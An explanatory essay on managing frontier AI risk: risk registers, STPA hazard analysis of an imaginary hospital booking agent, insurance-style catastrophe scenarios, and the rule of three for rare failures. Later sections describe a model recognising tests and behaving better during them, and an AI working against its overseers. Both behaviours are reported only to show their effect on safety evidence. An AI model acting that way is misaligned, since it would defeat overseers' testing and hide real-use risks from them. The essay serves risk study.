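# Managing the risks of technology its builders do not fully understand

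## What builders do not know and what risk management asks of them

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong with a product or activity, judging how likely and how bad each possibility is, and reducing the danger to a level that somebody has agreed to accept. Nuclear operators, airlines, drug companies and government departments practise it. More recently, the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, have begun to publish their own risk policies.

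Risk management normally starts with a list of the ways a system can fail, called its failure modes, which people then address one at a time. This works well when the builders understand the system or have seen enough similar ones fail, but less well when they cannot complete the list. Frontier AI is the current example, though nuclear power, offshore oil and spaceflight have all had accidents that began with something missing from the list. Engineers and regulators both face the question of how much of the method still works when the list is incomplete, and what could replace the rest.

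### The cycle and the missing row

Many organisations manage risk using some version of ISO 31000, a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses it to divide risk management into five steps.

In planning, an organisation settles what system it is assessing, where the system's boundaries lie, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable. The New South Wales Government's *Risk Management Process*, a guide for public agencies, sums up the next step, identification, in one question: "What can happen and why?" In analysis, the organisation estimates how likely each event is and how much harm it would do, and checks what protections already exist and what happens if they fail. In evaluation, it compares the results with the limits set in planning. In mitigation, it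 reduces any risk that is too high and assesses again, repeating this until the risk is acceptable or it abandons the activity. The guide also lets an agency share a risk, for instance by insuring against it. Ziosi and colleagues leave sharing out of mitigation because insurance pays for harm without preventing it.

Developers record the risks they identify in a risk register, a table with one row for each risk. Here is a register for an imaginary chatbot, with invented numbers. "Expected harm" is the yearly chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. The developer has decided to accept a total expected harm of no more than 40 points.

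| Failure mode | Chance per year | Harm (points) | Expected harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user obtains working malware | 0.10 | 200 | 20 | Filter on code requests |
| The chatbot gives a wrong drug dose | 0.50 | 30 | 15 | Send dosing questions to a pharmacist |
| Over months of chats, it encourages a user in a dangerous plan | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | Review of long conversations |

The total is 85, so the developer holds the release back and works on the third row first. Now suppose that nobody thought of the third row. It gets no estimate during analysis, so at evaluation the developer compares a total of 35 with the limit of 40 and releases the chatbot. The developer still adds the malware filter, which halves the chance in the first row and lowers the calculated total to 25, a cut of 29 per cent. The true total falls only from 85 to 75, a cut of 12 per cent, and is still nearly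 double the limit. Repeating the cycle does not correct this unless somebody reopens identification, because each pass re-examines the same two rows.

The total risk is R = Σ pᵢhᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each listed failure mode and hᵢ is the harm it would cause. The formula has no way to mark a failure mode as "unknown", so leaving one out has the same effect on R as listing it with p = 0, as if it were impossible.

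The textbook chapter *Risk Identification* makes the same point about omissions but warns against trying to list everything. It says the skill lies in finding the right risks, at a level of detail that suits analysis. Nobody can analyse a register of ten thousand rows. A more modest remedy is to record how the list was made. Ziosi and colleagues want a register to include its scope, its assumptions, the methods used to find the risks, and dated changes. Such notes cannot supply a missing risk, but they show where nobody looked. If the chatbot's register noted "tested in single conversations only", a reviewer would have somewhere to start.

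AI developers currently promise little about looking for previously unknown risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The scores measure only published commitments, and a company may well do more than it publishes.

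### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

A missing row is a different problem from a row with a doubtful number, but everyday language doesn't clearly distinguish them. The economist Frank Knight drew part of the distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" when people can measure the odds and "uncertainty" when they cannot.

A roulette player faces risk in Knight's sense, because she can work out her chance of losing before the ball moves. Someone opening a café faces uncertainty. She can list the possible outcomes, such as thriving, barely surviving or closing, but she has no good odds for them. ISO (2015), in a handbook for small and medium-sized firms, says about half of such firms close before completing their fifth year. But that figure averages over dentists, garages and software companies, so it is a poor guide to the chances of this particular café. The border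 between risk and uncertainty is blurry because people often have a number but disagree about whether it applies to their case.

Ignorance means that an outcome is missing from the list of possibilities people have considered. Suppose a couple buying a house check for damp, bad wiring and noisy neighbours. The following summer, honey runs down the bedroom wall because bees have been nesting in the cavity. The couple had never thought about bees, so they had not even judged them unlikely. A local beekeeper could have warned them, so their ignorance was curable. Ignorance is harder to cure when no one anywhere has described the failure, and the term "unknown failure modes" strictly refers to failures of this kind.

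The official vocabulary is too broad to separate these cases. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and uncertainty as any lack of information about an event, its consequences or its likelihood. These definitions cover both the café and the bees. Safety standards define risk more narrowly, as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A manager can calculate risk in this sense, but only after someone has identified the harm.

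The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Good records on enough similar cafés would give the owner usable odds, which turns uncertainty into risk. Ignorance can't be reduced by counting, and ends only when somebody thinks of the event or it happens. An AI developer faces all three conditions in a single product. It can put the same thousand forbidden questions to a model and measure how often the model answers, which is close to risk. The number of competent criminals who will try those questions next year is uncertain. The developer also faces ignorance, because the product could lead to events that nobody has thought of.

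### Three gaps in understanding

Builders may not know why a component behaves as it does. An alloy may crack, for example, and no metallurgist can explain it. Builders may also understand each component but not how the components affect each other. A pump and a pipe may each pass inspection, and then the pump's vibration shakes the pipe loose. Or builders may understand the whole product but misjudge how people will use it. The maker of a well-made ladder may not foresee customers laying it flat between two trestles and standing on it.

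Builders often work with technology they do not fully understand. Aircraft designers have no complete theory of turbulence, and doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism nobody has established. Requiring full understanding would rule out almost all technology. A gap in understanding arguably matters when it could hide a serious failure that the builders cannot exclude using what else they know.

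The aircraft wing shows how other knowledge can make up for an incomplete theory. The designers know the speeds, altitudes and loads that the aircraft will meet. They test the wing across that range, and pilots stay inside it. The designers do not fully understand turbulence, but they know nearly all the conditions in which the wing will be used, so testing can stand in for theory. Gaps in knowledge are worse in combination, because without limits on use the same tests would cover an unknown fraction of what the wing will go through.

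Frontier AI has all three gaps. The gap about components comes from how developers make a model. A conventional program follows instructions that programmers wrote, and when it misbehaves they can usually trace the fault to particular lines. The developers of a frontier model instead write the code for a training process. The model is an enormous set of numbers, called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly has the model predict pieces of text, measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Further training adjusts the weights again, using ratings or sample answers from people or other AI systems. No one writes the rule by which the finished model will respond to a given request, so developers cannot trace a bad response to a line that someone wrote.

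Developers also cannot reliably infer what a model can do from its training data. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that removing material from the data may keep a model from acquiring complex knowledge, such as parts of science and engineering, but not simpler tendencies, such as toxic language. They list the relation between training data and model capabilities among the questions researchers have yet to answer.

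The other route is interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Developers can already use some of its methods to monitor internal activity for warning signs, or to alter that activity while the model is producing an answer and steer it away from harmful output. According to Ziosi and colleagues, studies of steering in large models keep finding cases it fails to cover and unintended side effects, and they judge such controls too brittle to give meaningful assurance of safety. Patchy understanding would produce such side effects, but steering is an imperfect test of understanding, since one can understand a mechanism and still lack a good way to control it.

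The second gap, about interaction, appears as soon as a model is deployed. The product combines the model with filters, monitors, software tools and sometimes other models, often from several suppliers. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list the dependencies among these parts, so problems can be missed where one supplier's part connects to another's. Most tests examine a model in isolation. Testers may also give it less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. The tested and deployed systems then have different capabilities, even though the model's weights are identical.

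A general-purpose model has no limits on its use equivalent to the wing's permitted range. Other firms retrain it for their own sectors, and people bring it any request they can put into words. Some people deliberately search for failures. Ziosi and colleagues note that participants in one public competition compiled more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

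Harm can also build up without an attacker. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over months of separate conversations, ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Developers evaluate many of their controls on short exchanges, which cannot reveal a pattern that takes months to form.

An AI developer therefore cannot easily do as aircraft designers do and compensate for a weak theory of a component by tightly limiting its use. It can restrict who gets access and for what purpose, but each restriction gives up some of the generality that customers pay for.

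### Which problems need new methods

Ziosi and colleagues give reason to doubt that frontier AI needs an entirely new kind of risk management. They reviewed the literature on each step of the cycle, listed the open problems, and sorted them by cause. Some problems remain open because researchers lack scientific or technical consensus, so there is no agreed answer to put into a standard. Others arise because frontier AI breaks the assumptions of an established method. The rest are failures of implementation, where experts broadly agree and the established framework fits, but organisations apply it badly or not at all. The 39 problems divide as follows, according to the labels Ziosi and colleagues gave them.

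| Step | Lack of consensus | Misfit with established frameworks | Poor implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Identification | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 19 | 12 |

Misfit is the largest group, and it includes the missing row. Ziosi and colleagues ask how developers can identify unknown risks that existing techniques capture poorly, and how they can identify events without precedent. Both questions are labeled misfit. A third question about identification, labeled implementation, is how to examine systematically the way people access and deploy a model, as well as what it can do. Developers could start on this question with the methods they have.

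The table does not measure how difficult each step is. Ziosi and colleagues offer the list as illustrative, and they warn that a step may have few problems listed because people have explored it too little to say what is wrong. Identification has five problems against eleven for analysis, but that may only mean it has been explored less. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The question of what objectives to give an AI system is labelled as implementation, yet the paper describes an ongoing disagreement over whose values those objectives should reflect.

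Still, twelve of the 39 problems do not need a new framework. They include persuading organisations to plan for foreseeable misuse, making outside assessors properly independent, applying risk limits consistently across companies, and linking incident reports to repairs. These may be hard for other reasons, such as money and competition, but a better theory of unknown failures would not solve them.

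Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies against criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so the absolute scores deserve some caution. The gap between 18 and 54 is more informative, because at least one competitor has already committed in writing to each practice that accounts for it.

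That gap is widest in governance (who decides, who checks and who can object), where the median score is 20 per cent and the best available practice would reach 75. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Ziosi and colleagues mostly set governance aside to keep their review manageable, so twelve is probably too low a count of the problems that existing methods could address.

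## Finding hazards without a list of failure modes

In the chatbot example, the most dangerous hazard was missing from the register because nobody had thought of it. Engineers try to prevent such omissions with hazard analysis, a family of procedures that take an analyst through a design in a fixed order so that she considers possibilities she would otherwise skip. The older procedures start from the parts of a system or the steps of a process, and the analyst has to know a good deal about how those work. Some newer ones start from the harm and require less knowledge of the parts, but they require more knowledge of other things, which AI developers don't always have either.

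### Starting from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a parts list. For each part, the analyst writes down every way it can fail, what the failure does to the rest of the system, and how bad the result would be. A valve in a heating system can stick open, stick shut or leak. If it sticks shut, pressure builds in the boiler, so the designer adds a relief valve. The analyst needs a complete parts list and experience of how each part breaks. To rank the failures by risk, she also needs failure rates, which manufacturers get by running many copies of the same part.

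To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with one event she wants to avoid and looks for its direct causes. She joins the causes with "and" or "or", then does the same for each cause until she reaches faults whose rates she knows. Suppose a hospital loses power only if the mains fails and the backup generator then doesn't start. If the mains fails in 10 per cent of years and the generator fails to start one time in 20, the yearly chance of losing power is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. She can multiply the two figures only if the failures are independent, and a flood could cause both. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft with a system for clearing smoke after a battery fault. In 2013 a battery malfunction cut the power to that system.

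HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through the design section by section, states what each section should do, and applies guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" to that statement. For a pipe that should carry coolant to a reactor, the guidewords give no flow, too much flow, too little flow, backward flow, and something other than coolant in the pipe. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. The team can begin without a list of faults, but it needs a precise statement of what each section is for, because otherwise it can't tell what counts as a deviation.

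Leveson and Thomas object that all three methods involve taking a system apart and studying the pieces, or chains of events, separately. That works if the pieces behave the same alone as together and do not affect each other indirectly. In one of their counterexamples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. On Washington state's car ferries, the motion of the ferry triggered the device, and nobody could drive the rental cars off on arrival. The ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. An FMEA of the car would have listed the ways the device could fail, but the device had worked as intended. A HAZOP team studying the car and the ferry together might have caught the problem, but nobody had an obvious reason to study them together.

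A frontier model doesn't have a useful parts list, since no single weight has its own job or a familiar way of breaking. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, adds that FMEA assumes random failures with measured rates, such as a component wearing out. Software failures are systematic, caused by design flaws that remain until someone changes the design. Examining the design reveals even less when the behaviour comes from training. HAZOP is also hard to apply, because nobody has written down the intended answer to every request. The older methods are still useful for the servers and power supplies around the model.

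### Starting from the losses

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the view that safety is a problem of control. In her view, accidents happen when the person or machine controlling a process gives the wrong command or fails to give the right one. A broken part can cause this, but often the cause is an inaccurate model of the situation.

An imaginary hospital has an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. Patients write to the agent, and it books, moves and cancels their appointments in the hospital's database. Booking clerks can overrule it.

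The analyst starts with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. Patients, doctors and managers might list harm to a patient from late treatment, a leak of private medical information, and wasted clinic time. They don't need to know anything about language models to write this list.

Next she turns the losses into hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Two examples are "a patient has no appointment before the deadline her doctor set" and "a patient holds a booking that no doctor can keep". In the first, the hospital can't control whether the patient stays well without an appointment, but it can control the booking. "The database crashes" is a cause rather than a hazard, and an analyst who starts there may overlook other causes. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about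 seven to ten hazards. Reversing each one gives a safety constraint, such as "every patient with a deadline must have an appointment before it".

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The clinic manager sets booking rules for the clerks and the agent. The clerks can reverse the agent's edits. The agent sends commands to the database and receives the current bookings. Every controller acts on a process model, its internal picture of the situation, and needs feedback to keep that picture accurate. The diagram alone can sometimes reveal a flaw. Here it would show that a clerk and the agent can edit the same booking without either being notified of the other's latest change.

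The analyst considers four ways each command in the diagram could be unsafe. Here are the four for the command to move an appointment.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | A doctor marks a scan as urgent and the agent leaves it in next month's slot | Missed deadline |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | The agent moves a cancer check-up past the doctor's deadline | Missed deadline |
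| The timing or order is wrong | The agent gives up the old slot before it has secured a new one | Missed deadline |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | While moving a sick doctor's whole clinic, the agent stops after 12 of 30 patients | Booking no doctor can keep |

The last row applies only to commands that take time to carry out. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". That is plausible as a way of sorting commands, since a command is either given or not, and one that is given has a timing and perhaps a duration. But an unsafe command also has a context, such as "past the doctor's deadline", and the analyst has to supply the contexts herself, so she can miss an unsafe command even if the categories are complete. For example, if she doesn't know that some patients need an interpreter, she won't notice that moving an appointment can leave one of them without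 one.

Finally, she writes causal scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about or how a safe one could fail to take effect. Perhaps the doctor typed the deadline into a free-text note, but the agent's tool for reading bookings omits notes, so the agent treats the cancer check-up as routine. Or the agent picks a good date, and an old scheduling program overwrites it during the night. Nothing has broken in either case. Thomas (2025) sets out a more formal procedure for this step in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly because newcomers can get stuck on it and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

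The hospital can now give deadlines their own field in the database and use separate software to block any move past them. The software blocks the move whether the agent misread a message, made up a date or obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a patient's email, so the analyst did not need a list of the ways a language model goes wrong. The overwriting program needs a separate fix.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortened version of STPA to derive formal rules. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, revealing the reason. The paper derives a requirement from this loss of privacy: emails must leave out private details unless the user agrees. It then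 turns the requirement into a rule that no email may contain data private from its recipient. Software outside the agent would check each use of a tool and block it, allow it or refer it to the user. The software would also ensure that certain actions follow others, such as an email to every attendee after a change.

Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a model of the system written in Alloy, a language for checking designs. Without the rules, the checker quickly found leaks. With them, it found none, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. But the checker covered only sequences of limited length in a simplified model, and they had yet to build the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The rules also depend on correct labels. If someone marks a private event as public, the email still goes out. They chose an agent with a narrow job because they think it is hard to write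 precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

STPA also needs an accurate control structure. According to Leveson and Thomas, mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the analysis, because an analyst who labels a command as feedback will still examine what happens if the signal comes late or not at all. That seems right for a mislabelled arrow in the diagram, but a missing arrow is more serious. If nobody tells the analyst about the old scheduling program, she has no reason to ask what it might overwrite. Missing arrows are likely in AI products because, as Ziosi and colleagues noted, there is no standard way to list dependencies.

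### Whether STPA finds more

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some of these comparisons the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. Hiding an accident is a good test, since the analysts can't work back from the answer. But the handbook gives no counts, and for details of some of the comparisons it refers readers to talks at MIT's own workshops on the method. The claims would deserve much more weight if independent teams had analysed the same design by different methods, with equal time and a hidden accident to find.

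The evidence is thinner for frontier AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published safety argument about overseeing an AI system. Mylius found that it could identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggests using it to check for gaps in existing safeguards such as capability tests. This was a case study by one author, so it shows that STPA can be applied to such a problem but not how much it adds.

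The claim about cost is also in doubt. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost as the main constraint on wider use of this kind of analysis. Language models can do some of the work, but their mistakes may end up in the analysis. The paper therefore applies STPA to the AI tools that perform STPA. The hazards it reports include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed before anyone has resolved its errors.

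### Adapting the analysis to general-purpose models

STPA suits a system with a defined job because the analyst can examine its commands one by one. A general-purpose model can take part in too many activities for this approach, so analysts need another way to begin.

An analyst can find hazards by working backward from a consequence. Suppose thousands of patients across a region miss treatment in the same week. Either their bookings vanished or they received the wrong dates. For the bookings to vanish, someone or something with permission to delete them in bulk must have done so, and the backups must have failed. At each step, the analyst considers whether an AI system could do this or help a person do it. The reasoning resembles a fault tree, except that the branches needn't end in faults with known rates. Here it leads her to the booking agent's permission to delete, which she might never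 have examined if she had only tested how well the agent handles single appointments.

Analysts can also work forward from the model. Ziosi and colleagues point to Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) as an early attempt at a systematic method of identifying and analysing risks from frontier AI, building on established practice in nuclear power and aviation. One way to organise such an analysis is by capability, knowledge and affordance. A capability is something the model can do, such as write database commands. Knowledge is information it has, such as how common hospital software arranges its records. An affordance is something its surroundings let it do, such as use a tool that runs any command it receives. None of these is alarming alone, but together they let an agent meant to move single appointments erase a clinic's entire list.

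Going through the combinations also helps the hospital see where to intervene. For example, swapping the tool for one that moves a single appointment at a time is easier than removing knowledge from a model. The drawback is the amount of work, since ten entries under each heading give 1,000 combinations. The analyst has to group them or decide which to skip.

Forward analysis is limited by the developers' incomplete knowledge of what the model can do. An analyst who works backward from a harmful consequence avoids this limit, but she has to think of the consequence first. Using both methods gives her two chances to notice the same hazard.

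Analysts can often take their headings from the taxonomies, or classifications, of AI risks and harms that researchers keep publishing. The objection is that a team that has written something under every heading may feel that it has finished, although the headings cover only the risks those researchers had in mind. Khlaaf makes a related complaint that attempts to collect all the possible harms of AI don't show how a harm would arise in a particular system, how likely it would be there, or how to find it.

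A defender of taxonomies can reply that they work better as prompts than as inventories. Khlaaf herself proposes a taxonomy whose headings describe the circumstances of use, including the application, the people involved and the interfaces through which harm could spread. Analysts must consider every heading even where they expect no risk, much as a HAZOP team must try every guideword, and she encourages them to add more. This partly answers the objection. To address the rest, a team could keep a list of problems that fit none of the headings. If the list keeps growing, the taxonomy is incomplete. An empty list is weaker evidence that it is complete, because people who search by heading tend to find what the headings describe.

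### Dark Speculation

A heading such as "attack on infrastructure" is too vague for anyone to estimate the cost. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing detailed stories of catastrophes and having insurance underwriters quantify them. The precedent is a US programme in which insurers estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with the wind from the south-west. These details let an insurer look up which properties it covers downwind, even though no such attack has happened.

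Carpenter and colleagues want similar stories about AI. They cite Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who observed that hardly anyone has both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one. A sufficiently capable model could supply the skill to someone who has the wish. It would be better to study such an attack through stories than to wait for one to happen.

Catastrophes can be observed (they have happened), imagined (someone has described them, but they haven't happened), or unimagined (nobody has thought of them). Writing a story about an unimagined catastrophe makes it an imagined one. In each round of the procedure, an agency writes one story. Underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost, and update their figures for real events. The agency adds up the results, publishes them with the story, and starts another round.

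The mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss over a period t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in the period and each Z is the cost of one of them. This is a compound Poisson model. "Poisson" means that catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and that one arrival makes the next neither more nor less likely. "Compound" means that the cost varies as well as the number. If the average cost is ξ, the expected loss per year is λξ. With invented figures for the hospital, the calculation looks like this.

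| Group | Event | Rate per year (λ) | Average cost (ξ) | Expected yearly loss (λξ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | The agent books the wrong clinic | 4 | £5,000 | £20,000 |
| Imagined | The agent erases a clinic's whole list | 0.05 | £2,000,000 | £100,000 |
| Unimagined | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Carpenter and colleagues add the observed and imagined rows to get what they call the process-knowable risk estimate, here £120,000. They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history and identifies imagined events only by chance, with probability π. Her estimate is lower by (1 − π)λξ, where λ and ξ come from the imagined row. If π is 0.2, her estimate is £40,000, which is £80,000 lower.

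Whether she is £80,000 too low depends on whether the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues measure her error against their own estimate, so her lower figure counts as too low even if the underwriters are wrong. Suppose the agent would erase a list once in 200 years, a rate of 0.005 a year. The true total for the two rows is then £30,000, and her £40,000 is much closer to it than the speculative £120,000. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss figures, but they assume that these average out to zero. That is reasonable if the underwriters' mistakes are unrelated, but they may all err in the same direction if they have read the same alarming or reassuring articles about AI.

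Invented stories also don't count as data. For real events, an analyst can estimate the rate, λ, by dividing the number of events by the years of record, T. The variance of that estimate is λ/T, so it shrinks as the record gets longer. Invented stories don't lengthen the record, so they don't reduce the variance. The Atlanta exercise is a weaker precedent than it first appears, because insurers mainly estimate how much the attack would cost. Dark Speculation also requires them to estimate how often it would happen, which is arguably harder for an event that has never occurred.

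Carpenter and colleagues separate the people who write the stories from the underwriters who estimate how likely they are. Vivid events can feel likely, so a writer who also set the odds might alarm a regulator into banning a technology just because she described the danger vividly. Separate underwriters are freer to find the story far-fetched and give it a rate near zero. This helps only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If they are just as anxious, Carpenter and colleagues note, an analyst who never speculated may do better, because she might overlook the exaggerated threat.

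Carpenter and colleagues concede that the Poisson assumption is also doubtful. Attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and damage to a power grid can spread to transport and finance. An AI system working against its overseers might also prefer harms that nobody had written about. They therefore suggest keeping some stories private, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure that publishes its results every round.

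The stories may be more useful than the estimates. Carpenter and colleagues say a story can help with prevention only if it has at least one point where a different action would have averted the loss. In the hospital's story, that point is the tool that runs any command. The hospital can replace the tool without working out whether the agent would erase a list once in 20 years or once in 200.

The row for events nobody has imagined stays blank however many rounds the agency runs. Carpenter and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because neither analyst can see what belongs there. They admit in a footnote that an analyst who speculates diligently may come to underestimate how much remains unimagined, whereas a naive one might at least assume that it is very large. They recommend another round whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost, but this rule is hard to apply because the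 benefit depends heavily on the next event that nobody has yet imagined.

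## Estimating the chance of failures nobody has seen

A developer can estimate how often a product fails without first listing the ways it could fail, by running it many times and counting the failures. A failure that nobody imagined counts as much as one in the risk register. Testing might therefore fill in the row that Dark Speculation leaves blank. But the most serious failures are usually so rare that the tests produce none, and the developer then has to decide how much confidence to place in a record without failures.

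### What a clean record proves

Suppose a surgeon has carried out a new operation 60 times and no patient has died. Let p be the chance of death in each operation. If the operations are independent, the chance of n survivals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make such a run very unlikely, so a statistician rules out every p that would give it less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value left satisfies

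(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For the surgeon that is 3/60, or 5 per cent, so her perfect record can't rule out a risk of one death in 20 operations.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They say it applies to series of more than 30 patients.

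The rule gives an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says drug regulators want companies to use the rule for side effects that people report only after a drug goes on sale, which can make an effect look more common than it is. If 300 patients took the drug in trials and none had the side effect, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 100, even if the true rate is 1 in a million.

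The rule also works for hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about one chance in ten of such a failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. To demonstrate this rate, a tester needs n = 3/10⁻⁹, or 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one unit, or 340 years with a thousand units running side by side. If one of them failed, the total needed would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

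Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by calculating how long a program is likely to keep working. If a tester starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours, she must first watch it run for a billion without failing. She can test for less time only if she already has strong grounds to trust the program. In one of their examples, a tester who wants an even chance of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, must believe before testing that the program has almost an even chance of lasting a million.

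*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't reduce the testing time needed by enough. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose testers fixed each fault they found. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program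 and calculated that the last fault that needed fixing would take about 340,000 years to appear. Each repair can also introduce a new fault.

Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that testers can now simulate very long periods of operation. The doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted, including whatever checks the answers. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that others had attributed to them. How much a tester can show depends on the system and on the evidence she can collect.

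This matters for AI because developers can run many tests cheaply. A developer might put three million requests to a chatbot and have another program mark the answers. If the marker finds no harmful answers, the rule gives a limit of one in a million. But if the marker detects only half the harmful answers, the limit doubles to one in 500,000. In general, the limit is 3/(nd), where d is the share of failures the marker detects. The developer therefore needs to know d for every kind of harmful answer, including kinds nobody has described.

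### When the tests do not resemble use

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose a chatbot refuses 6,000 harmful requests in a row, which gives an upper limit of 1 in 2,000 on its failure rate. The developer then learns that a contractor wrote only 60 requests and reworded each one 100 times. If the chatbot treats all the rewordings of a request alike, the developer has run only 60 independent trials, and the limit is 1 in 20.

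The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions the product will face in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knows how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in the next. Testing therefore requires a good description of the conditions of use, though not a list of failure modes. Developers of a general-purpose model lack the kind of description that aircraft designers have for a wing.

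A product can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a trained model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Test requests often differ from real ones. For example, they may be unusually tidy or mention companies that don't exist. If the model detects such differences and behaves more carefully in response, it will perform better in tests than in use.

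Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would with a real user. If it recognises a share r of n tests, only the other (1 − r)n are evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/((1 − r)n). With 3,000 tests and no failures, the limit is 1 in 1,000 if the model recognises none of the tests, and 1 in 100 if it recognises 90 per cent of them. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no limit, however many are run.

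The developer doesn't know r, but it can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real users' requests, with the users' permission. This is more difficult for agents that act through software tools. For example, a realistic test of an agent that can erase a clinic's bookings has to simulate the clinic convincingly. Anyone who wants to rely on the rule of three has to justify a figure for r with evidence other than the number of clean tests.

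### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Engineers who can't test a system for long enough to measure its failure rate usually calculate the rate instead, using a model of the system and the failure rates of its parts. The calculation can easily give a figure of one in a billion, but that figure holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for a mistake in the reasoning. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The analysts have estimated P(X|A), the chance of a catastrophe if they are right. The chance that matters is

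P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

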